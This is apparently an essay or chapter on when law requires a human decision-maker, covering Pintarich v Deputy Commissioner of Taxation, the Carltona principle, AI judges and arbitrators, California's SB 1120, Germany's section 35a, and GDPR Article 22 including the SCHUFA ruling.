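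If a human decision requires weighing reasons, then neither refusing applications unread nor tossing a coin counts as one. A judge who tosses a coin is also as noisy as possible on a yes-or-no question, because the variance is highest, at 0.25, when both outcomes are equally likely. But people often decide without much weighing. An experienced judge may recognise a routine application and grant it in seconds, and we would still call that a human decision.

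Choice isn't enough to make a decision human, because the judge who flipped a coin was free to rule either way but ignored the merits. It is also hard to say how much choice the official has. She may have full legal power to grant an application, but she has only 72 seconds to decide, and her office may require a written justification when she disagrees with the machine but not when she agrees. The clerk has no discretion, meaning no legal freedom to choose between outcomes. If the clerk's refusals are still human decisions, choice isn't necessary for a human decision. If they aren't, replacing the clerk with software removes no human decision, and an objection to the change has to rest on something else, such as the clerk's ability to notice that an applicant has misread the form.

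Backing is the easiest criterion to satisfy, because a legislature can supply it with one sentence. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells Australian government departments that a law letting a computer decide must name an office-holder with ultimate responsibility, usually by treating the computer's decision as that person's own. The office-holder may be a minister or department head who never hears of the case. Where the agency is a separate legal body, the law may name the agency itself. Backing therefore identifies who must answer for a decision, but it is little evidence of who made it.

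Only the judge who adopts the draft meets all five criteria, although a machine wrote every word of her ruling. So who wrote the text matters less than what the judge did with it. If she would have adopted the opposite ruling just as readily had the machine drafted it, the machine decided the case, however long she spent on the file. The weighing criterion is therefore most useful when it requires that the outcome depended on a person's assessment of the case.

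### When people take part

Huq reaches a similar point by looking at machine decisions. People shape these decisions when they design and install the machine, so they differ less sharply from human decisions than they first appear to. If a program flags benefit claims for fraud, people chose the past cases it learned from, defined fraud, and set the score at which payments stop. If any human contribution made a decision human, every machine decision would already satisfy a right to a human decision. Huq concludes that claims to such a right are really about when people take part.

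One of Huq's examples, from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, shows why the timing of human involvement matters. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only when "one conscientious human being" looked into the result. People had been involved from the beginning, because they built the background check, but they knew nothing about Taylor. Nobody who could have known something about her looked at her file until after the refusal. A later review can correct such a mistake, but usually only for people who complain, and only after they have gone without the benefit for a while.

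The official with the 400 refusals takes part at the right moment, so a workable right would have to cover not only timing but also what she reads, how long she has, and whether she can change the outcome. The same difficulty arises in European data protection law, which limits "solely" automated decisions.

### The letter that was not a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax dispute, the Federal Court of Australia had to choose between some of these criteria. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 he owed about $1.16 million, of which roughly $821,000 was tax and $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive all the interest.

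The request went to an officer in Hobart named Celantano. After talking to Pintarich and the accountant, Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter, dated 8 December, said that the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this "payout figure" included an estimated interest charge. The sum was only about $17,000 more than the tax. Celantano had not read the letter before it went out, and at the trial he could not explain how the sentence about interest got there. He had meant to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office was still considering the interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed money on the basis of it and paid on time. In May 2016 the office waived only a very small part of the interest.

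Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest when it sent the letter, and could not use it again to reach a worse result for him. All three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt, but he lost by two to one.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached a conclusion about the date of payment but none about the interest, which he wrongly believed he had no authority to waive. The two judges took their test from an earlier refugee case, in which a tribunal member signed a ruling on the day further submissions arrived. Nobody doubted that the member had made up his mind, and the dispute was about whether his ruling had become final. The majority acknowledged the difference but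 saw no reason not to apply the test. They accepted that the outcome might seem unfair to Pintarich and might make official letters less dependable, but thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often.

Justice Kerr, who dissented, agreed that the test describes how officials usually decide, but wrote that this description "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He preferred to ask whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano's letter passed Kerr's test, which a tax demand issued by a dog catcher would fail. Kerr compared the letter to one that an officer dictates, gets back with a mistake in it, and signs without checking. A court order that fails to express what the judge intended is likewise still an order, and there are procedures for correcting it.

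Kerr also relied on a case about beach polo. Two organisations had applied to the Shire of Broome, in Western Australia, to hold a tournament on the same beach on the same day. The court in that case held that by granting one application the shire also decided to refuse the other, even without separately considering the refusal.

Kerr's argument is stronger, because an official can make a decision without making it properly. A person who loses a case on the toss of a coin needs the ruling to count as a decision so that a higher court can set it aside. If a ruling made without weighing anything did not count as a decision, the worst rulings would be the hardest to challenge. In Pintarich's case, the absence of human thought helped the tax office, and Pintarich, who had relied on its letter, bore the cost.

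The majority's reasoning also leaves more room for automation than it may appear to. Celantano's letter was a mistake, since nobody at the tax office meant to send what it said, but an agency that issues speeding fines by computer does intend each fine to stand. The majority said their test was a general statement that might not apply to every issue, and they were not considering a system that an agency had set up to decide by itself.

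### After Pintarich

The High Court refused leave to appeal in October 2018, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018). AUSPUBLAW's *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021) described a wider danger. Australia's federal judicial review statute lets people challenge a "decision". If a decision requires a human mental process, they might be unable to use the statute to challenge what a computer does alone. The danger is real, but Pintarich does not settle whether a "decision" under that statute requires such a process. The majority were interpreting the power to waive interest, and said that earlier cases on which decisions the courts can review were of little or no help with that.

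No later Australian court appears to have resolved the question. Australian governments use automated systems to make hundreds of millions of decisions a year, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *The Future of Administrative Discretions*. Huggins (2021) points out that judges treat a human mental process as a mark of a valid decision, while agencies automate with little or no human input. Huggins argues that both legal doctrine and regulation have to change. The article *Deliberation and automation* uses Pintarich to argue for a more flexible, modern reading of the word "decision".

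A Canadian judge has shown much less interest in what officials were thinking. In *Mehrara* (2024), the applicants challenged the refusal of a study permit that an officer had processed using a software tool called Chinook. They wanted the court to see the officer's working notes, among other things, but Justice Battista declined. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports his reason, which was that such notes are evidence of an officer's thoughts, and thoughts are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all". The applicants still won, because the officer's reasons did not deal adequately with their detailed evidence. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* adds that a decision may be unreasonable if the tool gave the officer a truncated view of the application. That would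 help someone whose refusal was one of 400 that day, since it is easier to prove what an official's screen displayed than what she was thinking. But the court was reviewing the quality of the officer's decision, and nobody disputed that the officer had made one.

Legislatures can avoid the problem by giving computers the power to decide. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel advises that a system needs express legislative authority before it can make an administrative decision under an Act. In 2026 the Australian government proposed an unusually wide authority of this kind for the national disability insurance scheme. The Human Technology Institute (2026) told a Senate committee that the bill would let the agency's chief executive automate many types of decision. According to Barlow, in *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented expansion of automated government decision-making*, the bill expressly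 covered decisions that involve discretion, evaluative judgment or the forming of a state of mind. Parliament passed it that August amid denials about automation, according to Weisenberger's *Robodebt encore?* (2026). The title refers to an earlier automated scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. A statute can give a computer's output the same legal effect as an official's state of mind, even if no one has weighed the case.

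### Whether a machine can judge at all

Some philosophers think this gap would remain even if a machine's rulings were identical to a good judge's. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues this with a thought experiment in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had imagined Martians who can predict human behaviour by calculating the paths of particles. Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds a "syntax monster", which uses statistical patterns in existing texts to predict, word for word, what any judge would write. Suppose people in one world make a Martian their judge, people in another make the monster theirs, and both judges order Tom to pay Chris ten shillings.

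Tom asks why he should pay. The Martian can say only that particles were arranged in a way that would have led a human court to print this order. The monster can say only that some patterns of letters tend to follow others. Neither reply tells Tom what justifies the order. A human judge would at least try to justify it, though the justification might be bad. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that in any legal system worth having, a ruling is expected to rest on a rationale of this sort, and that AI systems will always lack one because they work from correlations. Better technology wouldn't help, since the argument already assumes perfect predictions.

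The same machine could replace an economist, because economists' forecasts also rest on causes and correlations. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks it could even replace a literary critic, since a newspaper's readers do not need the rationale behind a review. The critic example is doubtful, because many readers would feel cheated if they learned the critic had never opened the novel. If those readers have no real complaint, then we are free to drop some expectations about how someone produced a text, and the argument needs a further reason why the expectation about judges is different.

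The argument is weakest where it moves from the monster to real systems. Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates that the monster has only correlations to go on, and rightly says that being able to describe a creature in a certain way does not prove that it works that way. But the same caution applies to AI. A physicist could in principle describe a human judge entirely in terms of particles, and the judge would still have a reason for her ruling. Likewise, a language model may have learned from statistical patterns in text and still rule as it does in a particular case because of a precedent. In the war crimes experiment, GPT-4o's decisions depended on the precedent, while the judges' did not. This makes it harder to conclude from the model's training alone that it had no legal basis for its answer, though it doesn't prove that the model understood the precedent as a reason.

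A related argument comes from the ethics of war. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. He obeys every rule of war. Most people would still object to sending him, and the objection must be to his reasons, because he acts just as a good soldier would. Purves and colleagues argue that an autonomous weapon cannot act for the right reasons either, even if it always picks the right target.

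Unlike a machine, though, the racist soldier has a hateful motive. A soldier who feels nothing about the people he kills would be closer to a machine, and the objection to him is weaker. Both examples also assume equal results. They may show that we should prefer the soldier with good reasons when the two would do equally well, but the better-decision argument is about machines that do better. If the indifferent soldier would kill two civilians by mistake and the conscientious one five, it is far from obvious that we should send the conscientious one. Acting for the right reasons is therefore best understood as a consideration to weigh against accuracy. This challenges the premise that no other consideration outweighs the machine's advantage, but it does not show that a machine cannot decide.

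### Judging judges by their opinions

The law professor Eugene Volokh rejects this whole line of argument. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he proposes that we evaluate "the result, not the process" and accept a system as a judge if it reliably writes opinions we consider sound, whatever goes on inside it. He counts the explanation as part of the result, because he expects that an AI judge would have to explain its rulings to be credible. Tom would therefore get a legal argument he could read and dispute, even from the syntax monster.

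Volokh's test is named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human performers do the same ten tasks, and a panel of ten experts grades the work without knowing who did what. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average person it would replace, so a program meant for the Supreme Court would compete with experienced appeal judges. For questions of law, the panel grades by persuasiveness. A program that can write a persuasive brief for either side can also compare its best arguments for each result and choose the stronger. Volokh reasons that if the panel members find the opinion persuasive, they have concluded that the result is correct.

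That last step works best where the experts already know the answer. A panel can also share a bias. Judges who leaned towards full compensation, like many in the road accident experiment, might well prefer an eloquent opinion that ignored the legal cap to a dry one that applied it. In a close case, a skilled enough writer could persuade the panel of either result, so the panel's approval would reflect the writing more than the ruling. Ten tasks are also too few to catch rare mistakes reliably, since a program that made a disastrous mistake in one case out of fifty would get through ten cases without one about 82 per cent of the time.

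The coin-tossing judge is a harder test for Volokh. Suppose she writes an excellent opinion for whichever side wins the toss. A panel that read a single opinion in a close case might find nothing wrong with it, even though she has not judged the case. But the panel could find this out by looking at more results, without looking inside her head. If she received the same file twice under different names, she would contradict herself half the time. Researchers could also change a fact that ought to matter, or one that ought not to, and see whether her rulings followed. They can run the same checks on a machine far more easily. So a good deal of what people want from weighing shows up in results, provided that the results include what the judge would have done if the case had been different. Such tests can't show whether anyone acted for the right reasons in the sense that concerns Purves and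 colleagues.

Similar tests are needed before the change Volokh calls the "AI Promotion". He suggests that courts first use AI to draft opinions for judges to review, and that if the drafts consistently persuade judges to adopt them, it would make sense to let the AI decide. But judges might also adopt the drafts because they have stopped checking them, a tendency known as automation bias. A court could test for this by mixing drafts that contain serious legal errors with sound ones and counting how many of the flawed drafts the judges signed.

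## Decisions the law does not allow to be delegated

Even a machine whose drafts passed every such check could not start deciding cases unless someone had the power to hand them over, and often nobody does. The last premise of the better-decision argument is that the law permits this transfer. Some of the rules that prevent it are about computers, but the oldest were written for people.

### Officials who act as the minister

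The basic rule is *delegatus non potest delegare*, which means that a delegate may not delegate further. If Parliament gives a power to a licensing board, the board cannot pass it to someone else, because Parliament chose that board to exercise it. FTB Chambers' *Government Powers* (2020) states that ordinarily only the public authority given a discretionary power may exercise it.

The rule applies however capable the substitute is. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a local board let the port manager suspend dockers, although the power to discipline them belonged to the board. The English Court of Appeal held the suspensions void, and the dockers did not have to show that the manager had judged them badly. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a council licensed a cinema on condition that it showed only films passed by the British Board of Film Censors, a private body. The court rejected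 the condition because it handed the council's decision to outsiders. Four years later, another court accepted a similar condition that let the council make exceptions. A council that let a supplier's software decide licence applications today would be in much the same position as the council in *Ellis*, but the arrangement might be lawful if the council kept a real power to overrule the software.

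Government ministers are an exception. During the Second World War, an assistant secretary requisitioned a factory from a company called Carltona, under regulations that gave the power to the Commissioners of Works. The company argued that a commissioner had to decide in person. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 1943, because ministers have too many functions to attend to them all. Under what is called the Carltona principle, a responsible official may use the minister's powers. Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions* that no delegation takes place, since in law the minister is acting through the official. The rules about how closely an authority must supervise its delegates therefore do not apply.

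A minister must still exercise some powers personally. In July 1973 the British government interned Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial. A junior minister signed the order, and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered the case. Adams twice tried to escape and was convicted both times. Government papers released decades later showed that a legal adviser had warned in 1974 that the Secretary of State probably had to consider each case himself. The UK Supreme Court quashed both convictions in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020) because Adams had never been in lawful custody.

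Lord Kerr relied mainly on the wording of the legislation, which had one paragraph for making a detention order and another for signing it, and let junior ministers do only the signing. He also gave weight to how serious it is to lock someone up without trial, perhaps indefinitely. Having to decide each case personally would not have overwhelmed the minister, since a later Secretary of State considered every such order himself. The courts had earlier allowed junior ministers to set minimum terms for life prisoners, but there were 274 such cases in 1990 alone. Policy Exchange, a London think tank, objects that the court misunderstood the Carltona principle, and has published an amendment to reverse the ruling.

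### A delegate or a tool

In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Sales (2025) warns them not to assume that the Carltona principle, set out in 1943 without computers in mind, covers automated systems. Legislators who gave a minister a power will seldom have thought about automation, so officials should first ask whether they have the legal power to decide in this way. The question matters mainly when nobody looks at the individual case, rather than when an official decides with a program's help. Courts will also have to settle whether a program's output is a "decision" in the legal sense, a question that divided the Australian judges in Pintarich's tax case.

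The reasoning in the Carltona case only partly supports letting computers act for ministers. A minister can answer to Parliament for a program as well as for a clerk. But the court let officials act for ministers because government could not have functioned otherwise, and a department with enough officials to do the work can function without handing decisions to software. The argument is stronger for a department with millions of claims and a long backlog.

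A department could answer the charge of delegation by arguing that the officials who approved the program made the decisions, and the computer only carries them out. But those officials would then have decided every case before anyone had applied, which exposes the department to a different charge. English law lets an authority with discretion adopt a general policy, as long as it stays willing to listen to someone who asks for an exception. An authority that refuses to listen "fetters" its discretion and acts unlawfully.

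Suppose a statute lets an office write off a debt if repayment would cause hardship, and the office's program writes off only debts under £100. A woman who owes £150 and has just lost her job gets a demand for payment. Either the computer decided her case, in which case the office delegated the decision without permission, or officials decided it in advance and so fettered their discretion. Both are unlawful unless someone at the office is ready to hear her. But if a statute cuts a benefit by 50 pence for every pound the claimant earns, a program that always makes this deduction doesn't fetter discretion, because the statute gives officials none.

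Sales concludes that it may be unlawful to automate a discretionary power without oversight by the person who holds it. He suggests that software might flag cases for an official to examine more closely. He also sees some case for automation, because people benefit when an authority applies its policy consistently, and the Supreme Court has sometimes held the government to its own policies. In the example of the £150 debt, a program that read the woman's letter and took account of her circumstances would not be applying a rigid rule. The objection would have to be that the office lacked permission to delegate the decision.

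### Legislatures that let computers decide

Parliament can allow a computer to make an official's decisions with one sentence of legislation. Section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998* lets a computer make "any decision" that falls to the Secretary of State under a list of benefits laws, as long as an officer is responsible for operating it. Parliament has lengthened the list several times and added universal credit, now the main benefit for people of working age. If a private contractor may make a decision, the contractor's computer may too. Australian social security law contains a similar power, which Services Australia's *Social Security Guide* lists.

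Section 2 permits a computer to make decisions, with no exception for discretionary ones, but it does not settle how the computer must decide. Counsel's *Good decision making* warns that a lack of human oversight may still amount to unlawful delegation or fettering of discretion. The benefits department once played down its use of computers. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a study by the law reform charity JUSTICE, the department insisted that it automated only steps in processing a claim and never the decision.

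Germany deals with both objections in section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, whose text appears in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*. A computer may issue an administrative decision by itself only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment", meaning latitude to apply a vague legal term without full review by the courts. Section 35a does not authorise any particular system, so another law has to do that. For example, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets public broadcasters issue automated decisions about the broadcasting fee, again only where there is no discretion or margin of assessment.

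*Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) traces section 35a to a reform of tax procedure. Legislators wanted the country's three codes of procedure, for tax, social security and general administration, to develop together. They are thought to have excluded discretionary decisions in order to confine automation to matters that computers could handle easily and courts could review in full. German tax law has a different test, which also takes account of the individual case. The tax office may assess a return automatically unless there is reason for an official to deal with it, and taxpayers can supply a reason by writing in a special box on the form.

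Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that German authorities have barely used full automation so far, partly because the rules are restrictive. They also mention that the constitution of the state of Bremen ranks man above "technology and machines", a principle they connect with Germany's preference for voluntary digital services.

The German rule excludes discretionary decisions, so it allows computers to decide where there should be the least noise to remove. People differ most when the law leaves them a choice, as in sentencing. When it leaves none, competent officials should already agree, although the federal judges in the road accident experiment did not always do so. The mismatch is a reason to examine the rule, but it does not prove the rule mistaken, because the legislature may have chosen to allow some of the variation in discretionary decisions.

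Elsewhere the law is less settled. Notes to a 2026 draft law, published by the Austrian Parliament, propose a statutory basis for fully automated written decisions, along with procedures that start without an application. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) announced a review and noted that the country has no overarching law on the subject. According to the Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025), which covers England and Wales, it is an open question whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to perform a particular statutory function. The programme calls the search for a coherent legal framework arguably the most significant current challenge in public law.

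### Decisions reserved to judges

Courts have stricter rules, and France adopted one of the earliest. Under its 1978 data protection law, no court decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour may be based on automated processing that profiles the person's personality. For decisions by officials and private bodies, the original law only prohibited using such a profile as the sole basis. Legislators have since rewritten the provision but kept this difference. A French judge therefore may not base such a ruling on such a profile, even if she weighs everything else herself. In the United States, by contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a sentencing judge consult a risk score within limits in *State v. Loomis*.

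The French ban covers using a machine as a tool as well as delegating the decision to it, but it applies to only one kind of tool. It would not stop a court from using software to work out which country's law governs a contract. Brazil has a similar, more recent ban. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) report in *JudgeGPT* that Brazilian courts may not use AI to predict reoffending from personality traits, although they are building their own language models for core judicial work.

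Italy's Law 132 of 2025 reserves a much wider range of decisions for humans. When courts use AI, the judge alone decides how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess the facts and evidence, and what ruling to give. A judge could not delegate a choice-of-law problem even to a program with a perfect record on such problems. The law does not forbid a judge to read a machine's draft first, so it leaves open how much she must do before the decision counts as hers.

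In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the ruling of a Cartagena judge who had questioned ChatGPT and quoted its answers when deciding whether an autistic child's family should be spared charges for treatment. The Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had consulted ChatGPT only after reaching a reasoned decision. It also held that AI may not replace a judge in weighing evidence, giving reasons or deciding, and told the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines. The ruling depends heavily on the order of events, which outsiders can rarely check, since a judge who asks a chatbot first and writes the reasons afterwards could produce the same document.

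These are national rules, but the broadest claim concerns international law. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), a report to the United Nations General Assembly (A/80/169), holds that everyone's right to a fair tribunal includes "access to a human judge". Satterthwaite is the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, an independent expert whose reports do not bind states. The right to a fair tribunal comes from article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires a competent, independent and impartial tribunal but does not specify whether its members must be human.

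The report gives very little argument for the step from one to the other. Its section on the legal framework states the conclusion in a single sentence, and a later paragraph repeats it and adds reasons, mostly ones that Satterthwaite heard from judges. These are that family cases need sensitivity and human understanding, that only a human verdict can respect a criminal defendant's dignity, and that AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision. Satterthwaite also quotes Pakistan's Supreme Court, which traced the legitimacy of justice to the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened". These reasons are not trivial, but the first applies to only some cases, and the claim that AI cannot reason is a general assertion about a fast-changing technology, offered without evidence. The points about dignity and being listened to need a fuller defence than a sentence each.

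Other parts of the same report support a better argument, based on judges' independence from outside pressure. Satterthwaite describes how governments or suppliers might gain influence over courts through the software they provide, and how Chinese courts use AI to monitor rulings and encourage conformity. A government that wants to sway a thousand judges has to pressure many people, some of whom will resist or complain, but if one model decides all their cases, the government only has to change the model. This objection is serious if a ministry or a company controls the model, and weaker if the courts own it, test it in public and cannot alter it without notice. It therefore supports strict rules about control more than it supports a requirement that every judge be human.

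Farooqui's *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* argues that the European Convention on Human Rights, like the Covenant, implicitly requires a human judge, because its drafters in 1950 took human judges for granted and because the European Court of Human Rights expects a tribunal to hear and consider the parties' arguments. The first reason is weak by itself, since drafters take many things for granted without meaning to require them. The second is better, but it depends on whether a machine that responds to each argument has considered it. The European court has not yet had to rule on an AI judge. Farooqui's proposed right would also be satisfied if a human judge merely "superintended" the final decision without making it. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which represents the continent's lawyers, goes further and wants judges barred from delegating any part of their decision-making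 power to an AI tool.

### Medicine and the use of force

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, may make that decision. The rule does not stop insurers from letting a program approve treatment. This asymmetry makes sense if legislators fear wrongful refusals more than wrongful payments. It differs from mean squared error, which weights mistakes in both directions equally.

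Under SB 1120 only a doctor may refuse a scan, so the law excludes accountants as well as programs. The state reserves the decision to doctors because their training and licence are evidence of competence. A program that was demonstrably better than doctors at spotting necessary treatment would therefore seriously weaken the case for the rule. Insurers' incentives would remain a problem, because a company could tune an accurate program to refuse more. The company can also put pressure on its doctors, but a doctor who gives in could lose their licence.

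The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, calls for weapon systems that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every target. An officer who switches on a defensive system that then shoots down incoming missiles for an hour may have exercised enough judgment, depending on what the officer knew about the area and the system. The laws of war require attackers to tell soldiers from civilians, whatever weapon they use.

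Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for over a decade within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In 2023 its members asked a group of experts to draw up elements of a possible instrument by the treaty's review conference in November 2026 at the latest. Many states favour banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest. The UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold further consultations, but it cannot bind the states that build the weapons. As of late 2026, no treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. An army is allowed to replace one competent gunner with another, so any ban on replacing the gunner with a machine has to rest on either the machine's performance or a moral objection to machines that kill,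 such as the argument from dignity.

### Acts that belong to one person

Some acts are so personal that the law does not let even the best human substitute perform them. Under German law, a couple must declare in person, with both present at the same time, that they intend to marry. People must also make their own wills and may not let someone else choose the heir. In federal elections, nobody may vote on another person's behalf.

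A program that can predict a woman's vote with complete accuracy from her messages still may not cast her vote. Her brother may not cast it either, even if he knows her mind just as well, so the objection is not about the limits of computers. An election is supposed to count what voters choose, not forecasts of what they would choose, even correct ones. For such acts, the premise that outcomes are what matter is false, because part of the outcome is that a particular person brought it about.

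Countries disagree about which decisions nobody can make for someone else. In England, a court may make a will for an adult who lacks mental capacity, but nobody may consent to marriage or decide how to vote on that person's behalf. In Germany, nobody may make a will for another person either. Britain allows voting by proxy, and a few places allow marriage by proxy, but a proxy who follows instructions is carrying out someone else's choice.

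The same test gives a mixed result for judges. A law professor who has not been appointed a judge may not decide a case, however good her ruling would be. But the state could appoint her, and would want to know how well she judges before it did. By contrast, no appointment could make her the right person to marry a groom in the bride's place. Reserving decisions to judges therefore makes performance irrelevant to who may decide a case today, but not to who should hold the office in future. Anyone who thinks a machine could never hold it needs an argument about the office itself, such as the claim that citizens should answer only to fellow citizens.

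### Choosing a machine as arbitrator

Parties to many private disputes can avoid the courts by agreeing on an arbitrator, usually a lawyer or an expert in their trade. They can also settle on any terms they like, or toss a coin. If they may give up their claims entirely, it is hard to see why they may not let a machine decide them. *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) relies on this freedom. It describes Arbitrus.ai, which decides contract disputes by itself, and cites the US Federal Arbitration Act as the system's legal basis. The Act enforces written agreements to arbitrate and the parties' chosen method of appointing an arbitrator.

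The paper is partly a sales pitch, since Gandall and McLaren run the company that makes the system. They say that it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. In their own test on 100 invented disputes, they found no fabricated material, no incomplete answers and two sources that did not support the point they were cited for. These checks are useful for assessing the quality of an opinion, but not for determining whether the right side won.

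The American Arbitration Association, a long-established provider of arbitrators, has been more cautious. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing, if both sides agree to use it. The system analyses the claims and documents and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and issues. The award is therefore a human decision, despite the system's name. The parties have consented to something close to a judge adopting a machine's draft, and what they get depends on how carefully the arbitrator reads the draft.

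Consent also has limits. French law requires the arbitrator in a domestic case to be a human being, even if the parties would prefer a machine. Where the law lets the parties choose, an employee or customer may have agreed to arbitration only by accepting a long standard contract, which is weak evidence that they wanted a machine to decide. And no contract can cover a criminal charge or an asylum claim, because defendants and refugees do not choose to deal with the state as they would a business partner.

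### What would remove each limit

These limits rest on five different reasons, and a change that removes one may leave the others untouched.

| Reason for the limit | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation: nobody has given the machine the power | A minister's power that no statute extends to computers | A new statute |
| Discretion: someone must be free to respond to the individual case | Section 35a in Germany | A fixed rule in place of the discretion, or a decision to let machines exercise it |
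| Judicial office: only a judge may give judgment | Italy's Law 132 | A change in who may hold the office |
| Personal act: the act counts only if a particular person does it | Marriage | A change in what the act means |
| Distrust of current technology: machines are not yet good enough | SB 1120, in large part | Evidence that they are |

Of the reasons for these bans, only distrust of current technology automatically weakens as machines improve. Even then, the statute stays in force until it is repealed. A Californian insurer could not start issuing automated refusals as soon as a program outperformed doctors, though evidence of its performance may persuade the legislature to authorise them.

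Many rules rest on several reasons at once. Sales says that AI is not well suited, "certainly at the moment", to judging whether someone is of good character. That reason for leaving discretion to humans may weaken with the next generation of models, but the reason that Parliament chose a particular official to decide will not. The judges whom Satterthwaite consulted also gave reasons of both kinds. If machines learn to reason about a family's circumstances as well as a good judge does, the objection that they cannot reason will no longer apply, and the argument for a human verdict will have to rest on the defendant's dignity.

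## Human involvement as a legal requirement, and what it achieves

European data protection law is less strict than the rules that reserve a decision for a judge or a doctor. It lets a computer do most of the deciding, as long as a person takes a real part. Lawmakers who write such rules assume that the person will catch the machine's mistakes, and researchers have tested that assumption many times.

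### Article 22, clause by clause

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018 to most companies and public bodies that handle personal data. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Police and criminal courts follow a separate directive with a similar rule.

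Europe's data protection authorities said in joint guidelines in 2018 that a company may not escape the article by "fabricating human involvement". They rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which a single click by an employee would be enough to avoid the article. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The official who signs 400 machine-written refusals a day would probably fail this test. Amsterdam's Court of Appeal took a similar view in a 2023 case involving Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software found signs of fraud. Uber said that a team in Kraków had reviewed the cases, but the court thought Uber had not shown that the team's role was much more than symbolic.

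A decision has legal effects if, for example, it refuses someone a housing benefit or cancels a contract. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of decisions with "similarly" significant effects, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and the rejection of job candidates by recruitment software alone. Under the guidelines, it also matters how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes the person from something important, so a poor film recommendation would not qualify.

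Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Article 22(3) requires an organisation that relies on a contract or consent to let the person at least obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. Under Article 22(4), a machine may use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

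Article 22 does not apply if an official takes a real part before the decision is made. If the machine decides alone under one of the exceptions, a person may have to review the case afterwards. One advantage of this later review is that the applicant can tell the reviewer something that was not in the file.

### When a score is already the decision

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to keep up payments. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose its data and delete entries that OQ thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave the score and a rough outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act, and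 a court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Article 22 covered the score.

SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice disagreed, ruling on 7 December 2023 that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the Wiesbaden court, an inadequate score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

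The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would have no duties to the applicant under Article 22, and the bank, which would have duties, would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judgment also confirmed that Article 22(1) is a prohibition, so a company must obey it even if nobody complains. The court dealt with an applicant's right to an explanation in a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025).

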